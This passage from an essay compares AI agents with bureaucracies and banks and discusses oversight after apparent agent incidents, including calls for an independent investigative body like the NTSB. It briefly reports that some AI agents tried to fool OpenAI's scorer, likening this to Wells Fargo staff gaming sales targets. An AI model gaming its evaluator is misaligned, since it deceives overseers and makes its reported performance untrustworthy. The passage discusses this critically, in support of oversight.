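The comparison with bureaucracies is more useful here than the comparison with libraries, because organisations regularly reach their targets by routes that nobody at the top specified. In 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. The agents that tried to fool OpenAI's scorer did something similar. At the bank, though, the routes were chosen by people, who could be questioned, dismissed or prosecuted. Farrell and colleagues themselves say that social technologies depend on individuals who can form new goals and act on a changing world. The analogy fails where AI agents take over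 the choices that employees would have made.

The comparison with printing presses and banks is still useful for thinking about oversight. People had to campaign for safeguards such as editors, libel laws and deposit insurance, and to keep revising them. The July incidents have already led to similar demands. A reader commenting on the online edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted a neutral body with the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, and suggested laws requiring AI companies to let it in after serious incidents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report before publication, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.
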